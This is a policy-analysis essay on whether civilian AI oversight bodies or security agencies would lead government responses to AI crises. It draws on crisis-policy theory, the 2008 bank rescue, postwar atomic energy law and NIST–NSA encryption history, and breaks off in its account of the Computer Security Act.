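# How existing institutions shape government responses to AI crises

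## The claim, and how governments make policy in a crisis

Governments have begun to set up public bodies that test and oversee frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of these bodies are civilian agencies, which sit outside the armed forces and intelligence services and work mainly under public law and open procedures. Examples include CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, and Britain's AI Security Institute. Security agencies, meaning military and intelligence bodies such as the Pentagon or the National Security Agency (NSA), are interested in the same models because a system that finds software flaws or helps design a pathogen affects national defence. Outside a crisis, both kinds of agency can help shape AI policy. In an emergency, a government must decide who takes charge, often within days, using the organisations, laws and plans it already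 has.

Some people who work on AI policy hope that a civilian regulator set up in advance would keep decisions in an AI crisis out of military and intelligence hands. They reason that a crisis opens a policy window, a short period in which large change is possible because a recognised problem, an available proposal and political will coincide. Leaders have little time, so they would turn to what already exists. The regulator would already have expert staff and working relations with the AI companies, so it would lead the response and the security agencies would support it. Research on crises helps explain why windows open and why governments use ready proposals, but it explains much less about why the regulator would lead or why security agencies would accept a supporting role.

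### Who argues it

*The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) gives the clearest recent version of the claim. It was written in July, after the White House had alternated for months between leaving frontier models alone and banning access to Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually skilled at cyberattack. The paper warns that if civilian bodies cannot respond to the next such episode, "intelligence agencies or the military could emerge as an easy fallback". It argues that security agencies know their own domains but lean towards secrecy and central control, adapt badly to technology that commercial firms develop, and have had little to do with domestic regulation.

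Their main illustration is open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and alter. Attackers can strip the safeguards out of such a model after release. If a dangerous one appears and officials have no tests, standards or defences ready, security agencies will find it easy to persuade political leaders that a clampdown is the only choice. Leicht and Phillips-Robins want CAISI to hire more people and build those tests now. (Phillips-Robins advised the commerce secretary, whose department houses CAISI, from 2023 to 2025.)

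The warning is that security agencies take over when the government lacks civilian capacity. It does not imply that they stay out when the government has that capacity, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins do not claim that it does. A town with a fire brigade may still call the army to a large fire. Anyone who wants a regulator in order to keep security agencies from taking over also needs to show that having one would prevent it.

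Leicht himself seems to doubt the second statement. In *Locked Down*, an essay on the events of summer 2026, he expects security control over AI to advance whatever anyone does, and he recommends many small measures to gain time. He wants civilian agencies involved because that preserves some political oversight and leaves Congress able to correct course. Once the important information is classified, he thinks, security control reinforces itself, because intelligence agencies can claim that only they have the relevant knowledge and nobody outside can check. In an earlier essay, *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, he had argued that this outcome was not inevitable, because private investors were paying for AI progress, competition among American companies was working, and the governing coalition had little appetite for an expensive state takeover. He acknowledged that an external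 shock could outweigh all of these factors, and *Locked Down* describes a series of such shocks.

Other writers start from how long it takes to build an institution. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that if governments wait until the risks and benefits are unmistakable before they start building capacity, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response. In the version published by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), they want governments to avoid overregulation in the short term while rapidly building institutions, information channels and legal authorities. Bullock (2026) gives top priority to cheap ways of gathering information, namely whistleblower protections, reporting requirements and transparency mandates. This is a good argument for having capacity early, but not yet for a civilian lead, because a well-staffed unit inside the NSA would also be capacity.

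Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, comes closest to stating the middle of the chain as a general rule. Its researchers drew on the 2008 financial crisis, the COVID-19 pandemic and the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack, and concluded that crises seldom produce new governance mechanisms and more often activate existing ones. They suggest giving national AI safety institutes formal roles in crisis response, but add that politicians would have to settle the competing claims of other national authorities. It is less clear how much their examples prove. One is an amendment on refrigerant gases that American officials had drafted years before countries adopted it at Kigali in 2016. Countries did use a finished draft, but they did so after a slow change in political alignment, not an emergency. The WannaCry example is more awkward, because the expert body that was ready,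 and that the government used, was a security agency. Chatham House gives a central role in British cyber crises to the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency.

The claim also applies internationally. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the United States and China should set up a channel on the testing and release of frontier models before the security establishments on both sides conclude that only unilateral state control is safe. The argument rests on the same reasoning that people under pressure use the channels they already have.

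### Windows, focusing events and ideas lying around

The American political scientist John Kingdon developed the idea of the policy window. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington to explain why officials suddenly take up a subject they have ignored for years. He described three streams that run through government more or less independently. In the problem stream, statistics, accidents and complaints compete for officials' attention. In the policy stream, specialists in agencies, universities and interest groups work on proposals. Most are dropped, and those that remain are technically workable, acceptable to the people who must adopt them, and affordable. In the politics stream, elections, changes of personnel and the public mood determine what leaders are willing to do.

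A window opens when something shifts in the problem stream or the politics stream. Large change becomes likely only if somebody brings together a problem, a proposal and political will before the window shuts. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. Windows shut quickly, whether because officials feel they have dealt with the matter, the news moves on, the minister who cared leaves office, or nobody has a workable proposal.

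In Kingdon's account, the solution usually exists before the problem it ends up attached to, which favours whoever has prepared, whether civilian or military. A Pentagon official with a draft order for taking over model testing is also a policy entrepreneur, and the draft may be as old and polished as any civilian proposal.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examined one common way a policy window opens, the focusing event. He defined this as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same moment. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that the policy response depended on more than the disaster itself. In the United States, a community of seismologists and engineers had proposals for earthquake policy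 and could press for them. Hurricanes had no comparable group, and large storms had correspondingly less effect on federal prevention policy. Congress had been arguing about oil spill liability for more than a decade when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

An AI emergency may fit Birkland's definition badly, because a company or a government tester can find a dangerous capability weeks before the public hears of it. He argues that when the public and officials learn of an event at the same time, outsiders can demand change before officials have settled the matter among themselves. If officials learn first, from a classified briefing, the people best placed to push for change are government insiders who already hold security clearances.

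The economist Milton Friedman stated the underlying idea in the preface to the 1982 edition of *Capitalism and Freedom* (reprinted in *Milton Friedman on the import of crises*, 2023). He wrote that only a crisis, actual or perceived, produces real change, and that when one comes "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He thought the job of people like himself was to keep alternatives alive until they became politically possible.

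Advocates of early preparation like this remark, but Friedman was talking about ideas, not institutions. A regulator, unlike an idea, has a budget that a rival can cut and a record that a minister can hold against it. It is an open question whether governments in a crisis pick up institutions the way they pick up ideas, and Friedman, who was describing his own strategy, did not address it.

### Long stillness and sudden change

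In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tried to explain why policy moves in bursts. They borrowed the term "punctuated equilibrium" from palaeontology to describe policy that barely moves for long periods and then changes abruptly. During the stable periods, a small circle of agencies, legislators and interest groups controls both an issue and the accepted way of seeing it. Baumgartner and Jones called this a policy monopoly. It breaks when critics change how the issue is seen and take it to a different venue, such as a court, another congressional committee or the White House.

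Their later book, *The Politics of Attention* (2005), adds a mechanism they call friction. Officials can attend to only a few things at once, and any decision has to get past committees, vetoes and budget rules. Small signs that circumstances have changed therefore get no response. But the gap between policy and circumstances keeps growing, and when the pressure to act exceeds the resistance, policy changes abruptly to catch up and sometimes goes too far.

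Friction can turn steady budget growth into rare, large jumps. Suppose rising risks justify adding $1 million to an agency's budget every year for twenty years. A government without friction grants twenty rises of $1 million. A government with friction ignores the shortfall until it reaches $10 million and then grants all of it, so the agency gets eighteen years of no change and two rises of $10 million. The average yearly rise is $1 million in both cases, but friction increases the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, from zero to $3 million. Each jump is therefore three standard deviations above the average. If yearly changes followed a bell curve with that average and spread, a rise of $10 million or more would happen about once in 740 years, rather than twice in twenty.

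Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far more common than in a bell curve. Jones and Baumgartner found the same shape in real data when they plotted yearly percentage changes in categories of US federal spending since the Second World War. Compared with a bell curve, there were more tiny changes, fewer moderate ones and more very large ones. Fat tails do not prove friction, since a similar pattern would appear if governments faced mostly small shocks and a few very large ones. Jones and Baumgartner answer that the pattern gets more extreme from congressional hearings to statutes and budgets. Those later stages involve more hurdles, so this is what we would expect if friction were the cause.

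The theory is discouraging for a civilian AI regulator. Because of friction, nobody raises its budget to match the risk in quiet years, so it will probably be too small when the crisis begins. When policy then changes abruptly, the circle that had handled the issue loses its hold on it. If the accepted image of a frontier model changes from a commercial product to a weapon, the issue may move to another venue, and the regulator's long experience with the old image won't help it much. Kingdon and Friedman suggest that leaders use what already exists, but Baumgartner and Jones suggest that they may also discard it.

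### The "Break the Glass" plan

The US Treasury's 2008 bank plan is a good test of how much preparation helps in a crisis, because officials who worked on it have described both the plan and what happened to it. According to *Bank Capital, Phase 1* (Jester, Nason and Norton, 2018), Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked his staff in February 2008 to explore options with the Federal Reserve, the central bank. The investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March. Swagel (2009), then a Treasury economist, and his colleague Neel Kashkari wrote a memo of options that went through more than a dozen versions that spring. In April they and Paulson took it to Ben Bernanke, the Fed chairman. The memo was titled "Break the Glass", and Bank Director's *Break the Glass* compares it to a fire alarm behind glass, for use only in an emergency.

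The memo listed four options for a banking system short of capital. The government could buy banks' bad mortgage assets, insure those assets, or buy stakes in the banks themselves. It could also refinance risky mortgages into government-guaranteed loans, so that fewer borrowers defaulted and the assets recovered some value. Swagel and Kashkari worked from an estimate that American institutions would lose $250 billion on mortgage securities, and had a $500 billion fund in mind. Paulson preferred buying assets because he disliked anything that looked like nationalising banks.

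The plan then sat unused because every option needed a new law. Swagel recalls that nobody could imagine Congress creating such a fund while the economy was still growing. Paulson and Bernanke could ask for it only by announcing that the financial system was close to collapse, and by then it might be too late.

They announced it to congressional leaders on 18 September 2008, three days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. On 20 September the Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal asking for $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets. Swagel writes that the broad options under discussion that week were familiar from the spring. The House of Representatives voted the bill down by 228 to 205 on 29 September, and share prices fell almost 9 per cent that day. Congress passed an amended version on 3 October. The Treasury's draft had barred any court or agency from reviewing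 the secretary's decisions, but Congress added an inspector general, an oversight panel and a role for its own auditors.

Within days the Treasury gave up on buying assets first. The eligible assets included more than 20,000 mortgage-backed securities, and officials heard that even test auctions would probably have to wait until December. A dollar spent on assets also bought only a dollar of assets, whereas Jester and colleagues estimated that a dollar of new bank capital could support $8 to $12 of lending. So the Treasury set aside $250 billion to buy non-voting preferred shares in banks, including healthy ones, and presented the terms to the banks on 13 October. The act permitted this by letting the secretary, after consulting the Fed chairman, buy any other financial instrument if he judged the purchase necessary for market stability.

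The rescue therefore used the memo's options but not its order of preference. The fund was larger than planned, and the Treasury bought shares in banks, which Paulson had resisted, instead of the assets he had favoured buying. Officials worked out the terms of the share purchases in ten days in October. Swagel insists that the Treasury really intended to buy assets, and also that a request to buy stakes in banks would have got no Republican votes in the House. If he is right, the law's broad wording helped the Treasury at least as much as the memo did.

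It is hard to tell how much the memo contributed. The fullest accounts come from insiders, one of whom co-wrote it, and we can't observe what the Treasury would have done without preparing. Outside economists were calling for capital injections anyway, and seven European countries were already taking over failing institutions. Waiting for the crisis also had a drawback. Swagel thinks the alarm needed to get the law through Congress helped frighten households and firms into spending less, though he leaves the size of the effect to later research.

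In the same crisis, having a specialised regulator already in place was not enough to put it in charge. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two giant government-backed mortgage companies, had called both adequately capitalised as recently as July 2008. Paulson asked his staff to check, and the Treasury brought in a team from the bank Morgan Stanley, which reported in August that both companies looked deeply insolvent. Swagel recalls that the regulator's examiners took some time to accept this. The regulator took formal control of the companies in September, using powers that Congress had given it in July. But the Treasury had led, using outside expertise, and needed the regulator for its legal power to act. All of these bodies were civilian, so the episode cannot show how a regulator would fare against the Pentagon.

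### The rival predictions

If a civilian AI regulator exists when the crisis comes and does not end up leading, several different things may have gone wrong.

Leaders may bypass a weak agency. *Soft Nationalization* predicts that the US government will gain control of AI companies one measure at a time as security worries grow, with no formal takeover and an increasingly unclear line between regulation and nationalisation. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* describes a quieter scenario, but offers no evidence for it. A couple of officials visit each company that is trying to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) and ask unofficially to follow its progress. The government then stays informed and involved until it is ready to take legal control. The legal means to bypass an agency already exist. Leicht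 points to export-control rules and to the Defense Production Act, which gives the president wide powers over private industry. Such bypasses would be unsurprising if, as the bureaucratic politics view holds, government decisions result from bargaining among agencies with different interests, information and powers, because a strong agency has little reason to work through a weak one.

An existing regulator may also be blamed for failing to prevent the disaster, and even abolished. After the financial crisis, Congress closed the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had supervised two of the largest failed lenders, and divided its work among other agencies. Nothing in Kingdon's scheme rules this out, because lawmakers can also use a window for reform to abolish a regulator. A regulator that had strong formal powers will have more trouble explaining why it did not use them.

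Leaders may instead keep the regulator but change its purpose. They can do this through layering, which adds new rules or tasks to an institution without removing the old ones, or through conversion, which turns an institution to new purposes while leaving its formal structure much the same. Either may follow from securitization, in which someone presents an issue as a threat to survival and others accept that claim, making measures outside the normal rules seem justified. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) traces this framing through twenty-five statements by American agencies, technical bodies and media. A change of purpose is the easiest outcome to misread, because the organisation chart would still show a civilian agency leading the response even if that agency spent most of its time on classified work for the NSA.

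Finally, the regulator may be too weak to be useful. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, distinguishes the ability to evaluate a model from the authority to act on the findings. He argues that when an agency can evaluate models but can't act on what it finds, the government falls back on emergency tools made for other purposes. Authority without a credible evaluator leads to restrictions that aren't based on tested findings. If he is right, a testing centre could do everything its supporters ask and give sound advice in a crisis, and another department could still make the decision under a different law.

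These outcomes can occur together. In 2008, the mortgage regulator had misjudged the companies it oversaw. The Treasury took over the lead but still needed the regulator's powers.

### Five questions for every case

Governments often name a lead agency, which is formally responsible for directing the response to an emergency. The title is a poor guide to what happened, because an agency can still hold it after being converted to security work or while others make the decisions. Answering five questions gives a more accurate picture.

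1. Could others lawfully act without the civilian body? If a president or a security agency has powers of its own, the civilian body takes part only by invitation. The mortgage regulator stayed in the room in 2008 because the power to take over the two companies was legally its own.

2. Could it answer in time? A finding that arrives after the decision is of use mainly to historians. The Treasury's auctions had this trouble, with tests due in December for a panic in October.

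3. Did others need something only it held? This might be expert staff, data, legal power, or access that companies would give to nobody else. Whatever rivals can hire or build for themselves offers weaker protection, as the mortgage regulator learned when Morgan Stanley's team went through the books.

4. Did leaders blame it for the crisis? If they did, its experience counts against it, and a reform that might have enlarged it may abolish it.

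5. Who could redirect or defund it? A body whose mandate rests on one official's signature can change sides in an afternoon. One that rests on a statute, with money of its own, at least forces the people who want to convert it to do so in public.

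## Atomic energy after 1945: civilian control created once the stakes were known

In August 1945, when American bombers destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United States had no civilian agency for atomic energy. The laboratories, the uranium and plutonium plants and the bombs belonged to the Manhattan Project, the Army's wartime programme under General Leslie Groves. Within a year Congress had voted to transfer them to a civilian commission. The case seems to weaken the argument for setting up a regulator early, because civilians gained control without one already in place, but how much it does so depends on what the new commission was free to decide.

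### The Army's bill

The Army had prepared for peace and had the only finished proposal when the policy window opened. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* traces the first draft law to the Interim Committee, which War Secretary Henry Stimson had appointed during the war to advise on atomic policy. The War Department turned the committee's work into a bill, which Congressman Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced in October 1945.

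The May–Johnson bill proposed a commission of military and civilian experts to control all forms of atomic energy (Garisto, *December 1945*, 2021). The commissioners would have served part-time and left daily business to an administrator. Serving officers could have held either post, and opponents feared that General Groves would become the administrator.

The project's scientists split over the bill. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and (with misgivings) Robert Oppenheimer found it acceptable, but many of their colleagues in Chicago and at Oak Ridge in Tennessee did not. They had put up with military secrecy during the war and wanted to resume the free exchange of results. They particularly disliked the penalties for security violations, of up to ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine. The Chicago group recruited a law professor, Edward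 Levi, who objected, according to the Nuclear Museum, that such a law would amount to the government judging how best to do research.

The scientists took their case to Washington. Senator Arthur Vandenberg delayed the bill with a parliamentary manoeuvre, and President Truman, who had supported it, changed his mind. The side with the finished draft lost partly because its opponents had built the bomb, and legislators had few other people to ask for an independent explanation of atomic energy. Congress also had time to argue, because the war was over and the Army kept the plants running. In an emergency, the same delay would have left the Army making the decisions.

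### The officers' place in the McMahon bill

On 20 December 1945, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that would create a full-time civilian commission. Groves thought it too weak on security, according to a history from Y-12, the weapons plant at Oak Ridge. He also objected to civilians keeping the bombs.

Opinion shifted towards tighter control of information in February 1946, when Canada detained people it suspected of passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. In committee, McMahon's section on the "dissemination" of information became one on its "control". Vandenberg, who had obstructed the Army's bill, now wanted a military board to oversee the commission's work. His first version would have required the commission to consult the board on anything the board thought relevant to the common defence. After public protest he narrowed this to military applications, and the board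 became the Military Liaison Committee. House members tried to reserve a seat on the commission itself for a military officer, but according to Atomic Archive, negotiators from the two chambers dropped most of the substantive amendments. Truman signed the bill on 1 August 1946, and the Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army at the start of 1947.

The liaison committee was stronger than its name suggests. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the War and Navy departments chose its members. The commission had to consult the committee and keep it fully informed on every matter the committee itself considered related to military applications. If the committee objected to a decision, it could appeal to the department secretaries, and either secretary could refer the decision to the President, whose ruling was final. The nine civilians on the General Advisory Committee, which gave the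 commission scientific advice, had no such appeal.

### What the commission could decide

The President appointed the commission's five members with the Senate's consent. Congress gave the commission title to all the country's enriched uranium and plutonium, any plant big enough to produce a bomb's worth, and every atomic weapon, which settled the question of custody against Groves.

The President, however, decided at least once a year how much bomb material the commission would make. The commission could build weapons only with his express consent, which he had to renew every year. He could order it to deliver weapons to the armed forces, or let the forces make their own. A military officer had to head its Division of Military Application. Congress also placed the commission's peaceful aims below "the paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security".

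Officials normally have to decide to classify a document, but atomic information was secret by default. "Restricted data" meant all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing bomb material, or generating power from it, except what the commission had decided could safely be published. Under a literal reading, if a university chemist worked out a better way to enrich uranium without government money or documents, her notes became restricted data as she wrote them.

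The penalties were surprisingly harsh given the outcry over May–Johnson. Anyone who disclosed restricted data to harm the United States or help a foreign nation faced up to twenty years in prison, and a jury could recommend death if the intent was to harm the United States. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had to investigate the "character, associations, and loyalty" of everyone the commission employed. The commission could not share even industrial know-how with other countries until Congress was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed. This restriction shut out Britain, a partner in the wartime project.

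Civilian control faced its first real test in August 1949, when the Soviet Union exploded its own atomic bomb. By then the civilian commission had a statute, a large budget and the country's leading physicists as advisers. Those advisers opposed a crash programme to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, and most of the commissioners agreed, but the military chiefs wanted the weapon. In January 1950 Truman told the commission to go ahead.

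Custody of the weapons also shifted to the military. Truman rejected a military request for custody in 1948, but in April 1951, during the Korean War, he gave the Air Force a small number of complete bombs. From Eisenhower's presidency onwards, the military held nearly all of the weapons, according to President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which distinguishes custody of a weapon from authority to use it. The transfers required no change in the law because the 1946 act already let the President give weapons to the military.

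In American constitutional tradition, "civilian control" means that an elected president commands the armed forces, and Truman, a civilian, would have commanded them under either bill. The scientists wanted a civilian organisation with independent judgment. They got one, but in the first serious crisis Truman heard its advice and did the opposite.

### Private reactors and a separate regulator

In December 1953 Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace at the United Nations, and he wanted American industry to develop nuclear power. *Atomic Energy Acts*, an encyclopedia entry, contrasts the policy statements in the 1946 and 1954 laws. Congress declared in 1946 that nobody could yet determine the effects of civilian use, but in 1954 it stated that atomic energy had peaceful as well as military applications.

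The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let companies own and run reactors if they held a licence. It covers construction permits, the revocation of licences, hearings and judicial review. Later chapters cover communicating, receiving, tampering with and disclosing restricted data. Congress also kept the Military Liaison Committee and left the rules on making and holding weapons largely unchanged.

The Atomic Energy Commission now had to promote nuclear power and police its safety, and critics thought it could not do both honestly. In a 1971 case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court found that the commission had not properly weighed the environmental effects of reactors and ordered it to rewrite its procedures. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave civilian licensing and safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The weapons work went to a separate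 agency, which became part of the Department of Energy three years later.

### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Whether any of this moved atomic energy out of the security establishment's control depends on what "security" means. The Copenhagen School, a group of scholars who worked in that city, gave an influential answer, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security* (1998).

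The idea began with the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that some sentences do things rather than describe them. A couple who say "I do" at the right moment are married. Wæver argued that the word "security" works in a similar way. As Baele and Thomson, in *Securitization Theory*, explain, an official who calls something a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means will stop it. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde broke the process into parts:

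- In a **securitizing move**, somebody presents an issue as a threat to survival.
- The **referent object** is the thing whose survival is supposedly at stake. It is usually the state, but it can be a culture, an economy or the environment.
- The **audience** consists of the people who must accept the claim. If they reject it, there has been a move but no securitization.
- **Extraordinary measures** are steps outside normal political procedure which the audience would not otherwise have tolerated.

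The theory concerns how people persuade others that a threat justifies suspending the usual rules, not whether the threat is real. Even though an atomic bomb is plainly dangerous, somebody still has to persuade others that the danger justifies doing so.

Truman made a securitizing move in his message to Congress on 3 October 1945, the day the May–Johnson bill was introduced. He conceded that the measures he wanted might seem drastic, but said atomic energy was too dangerous for ordinary ways of thinking. The referent object, or thing to be protected, was the American nation, and the audience was Congress. The extraordinary measures included a state monopoly on bomb material, a ban on patents for atomic weapons and the death penalty for some disclosures. Congress would probably not have accepted these measures for coal or aviation.

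The scientists accepted that the bomb was exceptional, but they made their own securitizing move, in which the referent object was civilisation rather than the nation. In *One World or None*, a 1946 collection of essays, leading physicists and others warned that atomic war endangered civilisation, and several called for international control. With civilisation at stake, national secrecy looks like part of the danger rather than the protection it seems to offer a threatened nation.

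The audience is the weakest part of securitization theory. *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) criticizes the theory's founders for never specifying how to tell when an audience has accepted a claim, or which audience matters. It cites a distinction between moral support and a formal mandate. When Tony Blair went to war in Iraq in 2003, he had a formal mandate from Parliament but lacked the British public's moral support. The atomic case is awkward for the theory in another way, because the extraordinary measures came three years before the speeches. The Manhattan Project began in 1942, and most of the legislators who voted its money did not know what it was for. Congress gave a formal mandate in 1946, after months of public argument.

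The Copenhagen School explains cases where nobody makes speeches about a threat as institutionalised securitization. If a threat lasts, governments build agencies and routines around it, and nobody has to argue the case again. Hansen (2011) observes in *Reconstructing desecuritisation* that such arrangements are especially hard to undo because opponents have no new claim to contest. The restricted-data rule is a very clear example, since after 1946 no official had to convince anybody that a new fact about plutonium was dangerous.

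### Four ways out

Desecuritization is the reverse process, in which an issue leaves "emergency mode" and returns to ordinary political bargaining. Buzan and his colleagues generally preferred it as a long-term aim because emergencies leave little room for disagreement. Hansen found that other scholars used the word for quite different things and sorted their uses into four forms.

In *change through stabilisation*, the oldest form, the parties stop treating an issue as an emergency while the wider conflict remains in the background. Wæver had in mind Cold War détente, when each bloc accepted that the other was there to stay and so had less reason to treat every dissident as a threat. The 1954 licensing system resembles this, because lawyers could argue about a reactor at a hearing while the arms race continued.

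*Rearticulation* goes further, because the parties settle the grievance that made the issue threatening. Hansen's example is the Danish–German border, which had helped cause two wars before a 1920 referendum and later minority policies made it an ordinary frontier. Atomic energy was never rearticulated. The nearest attempt, the American plan for international control, failed at the United Nations in 1946.

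In *replacement*, one issue stops being a security matter as another becomes one. Some scholars think this is unavoidable because political communities need enemies, while others accept only that it sometimes happens. Replacement poorly describes what happened with reactors, since the bomb had been a threat all along and no new threat had to take their place.

The last form, *silencing*, is hardly an improvement. People and their insecurity drop out of view. In Sierra Leone after the civil war, aid programmes treated men who had fought as a danger to the peace and paid to reintegrate them. They classed women who had fought as victims or camp followers and gave them much less. Hansen is unsure how well this fits the original theory. Something similar happened to people living downwind of the Nevada site where the commission tested bombs from 1951. The commission told them that the tests posed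 no danger, and Congress did not vote to compensate them until 1990.

### The Paris School's objection

Another group of scholars thinks this approach pays too much attention to speeches. Croft's *European non traditional security theory* links their view to Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans, and others call it the Paris School. They see security mostly as the everyday work of security professionals. Police, intelligence and border officers run databases, vet people, compile statistics and meet their counterparts abroad. Their expertise gives them authority over what counts as a danger, and their habits persist when ministers change. Baele and Thomson write that such practices can impose security measures without any securitizing move, and can also teach the public to see something as a threat.

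Hansen replies that politicians either approved the practice so often in the past that they no longer need to repeat themselves, or never approved it. If they never approved it, somebody can expose it, and the responsible politicians must then defend it or rein it in. This works for a border fence, which anybody can photograph, but less well for secret files. Hansen concedes that securitization can keep from the public the information it would need to object.

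The Paris School seems to explain the Atomic Energy Commission better. Officials sorted documents and read FBI reports every working day, and together their decisions determined who could do nuclear physics and what physicists could tell each other. In the most famous case, the commission refused in 1954 to restore Oppenheimer's security clearance, partly because of his left-wing associations. The charges against him had also included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. He had chaired the commission's scientific advisory committee when it gave its advice in 1949. His case is not typical, because Eisenhower had ordered his access cut off and the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, was a personal enemy. Less prominent employees went through the same process without a president's involvement.

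### A civilian commission or a security programme?

The best argument that the commission desecuritized atomic energy is the contrast with what came before it. In 1945 one general ran a secret programme that most of Congress had never heard of. Ten years later there was a public statute, a congressional committee on the subject, and a licensing system in which citizens could demand a hearing and go to court. By 1971 a local campaign could use the courts to make the commission rewrite its rules. This is ordinary political bargaining, and it is hard to see how it would have developed inside the Army. The commission also produced disagreement within government, advising against the hydrogen bomb. That advice failed, but a military body would probably never have given it.

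The commission's output counts against this. The American stockpile grew from a handful of bombs in 1946 to more than 18,000 in 1960, and a civilian agency built almost all of it, in quantities that presidents set with military advice. Its employees worked under loyalty checks and a secrecy rule stricter than the Army's opponents had expected. On this reading, the scientists changed only who was nominally in charge. The programme carried on, and it benefited because people who distrusted generals could no longer object to one running it.

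The second reading is more convincing for weapons throughout, and for nearly everything before 1954, while the first is right about reactors after that. One practical test is whether an outsider could contest a decision. Someone who objected to a reactor permit could get a hearing, but outsiders could not even find out how much plutonium would be produced for bombs the next year. When Congress broke up the commission in 1974, it divided the work along roughly the same line, with reactor licensing in one new agency and weapons production in the other.

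The secrecy rule may have harmed the commission more than the liaison committee did. In 1945 the scientists beat the Army by arguing in public, where their reputation had the most influence. Four years later the commission's scientific advisers had to argue against the hydrogen bomb in a classified report. They could not make the technical argument in the newspapers, and the public could not read their report until the 1970s.

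## Encryption standards: a civilian mandate that depended on the NSA's expertise

The Atomic Energy Commission had leading physicists to advise it, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the civilian agency that sets American encryption standards, had hardly any experts of its own at first, because nearly all the government's cryptographers worked at the NSA. NIST is part of the Commerce Department and was called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988. It now houses CAISI, and in spring 2026 officials disputed CAISI's standing relative to the NSA. NIST's standards bind civilian federal agencies, and banks, software firms and foreign governments often adopt them voluntarily. The NSA both protects American government communications and reads foreign ones, and these jobs can conflict because weak encryption makes foreign communications easier to read.

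### The Data Encryption Standard

The Brooks Act of 1965 made the National Bureau of Standards responsible for standards on computers that the federal government bought and used. The Bureau later decided that the government needed a single encryption method for its unclassified data. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978), Bureau officials knew of the NSA's experience and asked it to help judge the candidate designs. The Bureau called for designs in May 1973, got few responses, and tried again in August 1974. IBM then submitted the design that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

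DES scrambles data using a key, a string of zeros and ones that the sender and receiver keep secret. An attacker can always try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try. Lucifer, the IBM system from which DES descended, had 128-bit keys, while DES used 56-bit keys, which allow about 72 quadrillion (2⁵⁶) possibilities. The Senate committee found that the NSA had convinced IBM that the shorter key was sufficient.

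At a workshop in August 1976, Bureau officials said their existing machines would need 17,000 years to try every key. Most participants thought a purpose-built machine costing $10 million to $12 million could do it in between six months and ten years. One scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day by testing more than 800 billion keys a second. He overestimated the cost. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

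Critics also worried about the S-boxes, tables inside the algorithm that replace one group of bits with another. The NSA had indirectly helped with their design, and IBM kept some of the test results secret at the NSA's request. Outsiders suspected a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that only the NSA could use. The Senate committee concluded that the NSA had not tampered with the design, but the committee's full study was classified.

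The suspicion about the S-boxes turned out to be wrong. Academic researchers eventually discovered differential cryptanalysis, an attack that tracks how small changes in the input affect the output, and realised that the new S-boxes protected DES against it. The NSA had strengthened the algorithm before the public knew about the attack. Steven Lipner of Microsoft gives this account in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a review by NIST's outside advisory committee, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT), that includes reports from individual experts.

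The short key is harder to defend. Lipner notes that it made DES easier to build into the chips of the time. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who also wrote for the review, found no technical justification for it and thought it might be an early sign of the NSA's mixed motives. But an NSA evaluator from the 1970s said in Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) that the agency wanted the algorithm to be as strong as possible, because American banks would use it, and that nobody expected it to last so long. Felten reports that NIST has no written record of how the key came to be 56 bits.

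### A statute and a memorandum

In 1984 President Reagan signed a directive that gave the NSA control over all government computer systems holding "sensitive but unclassified" information. According to *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a history by the privacy group EPIC, Reagan's national security adviser John Poindexter then extended the NSA's authority to some systems outside government.

Congress responded with the *Computer Security Act of 1987*, which Reagan signed in January 1988. It made the Bureau responsible for protecting sensitive information on federal computers, but excluded classified and certain military systems. The Bureau had to draw on the NSA's technical guidelines, but only where it judged them suitable. The commerce secretary would issue the standards. The President could reject or change one, but could not delegate that power and had to notify Congress promptly when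 using it. The act provided no money to hire cryptographers.

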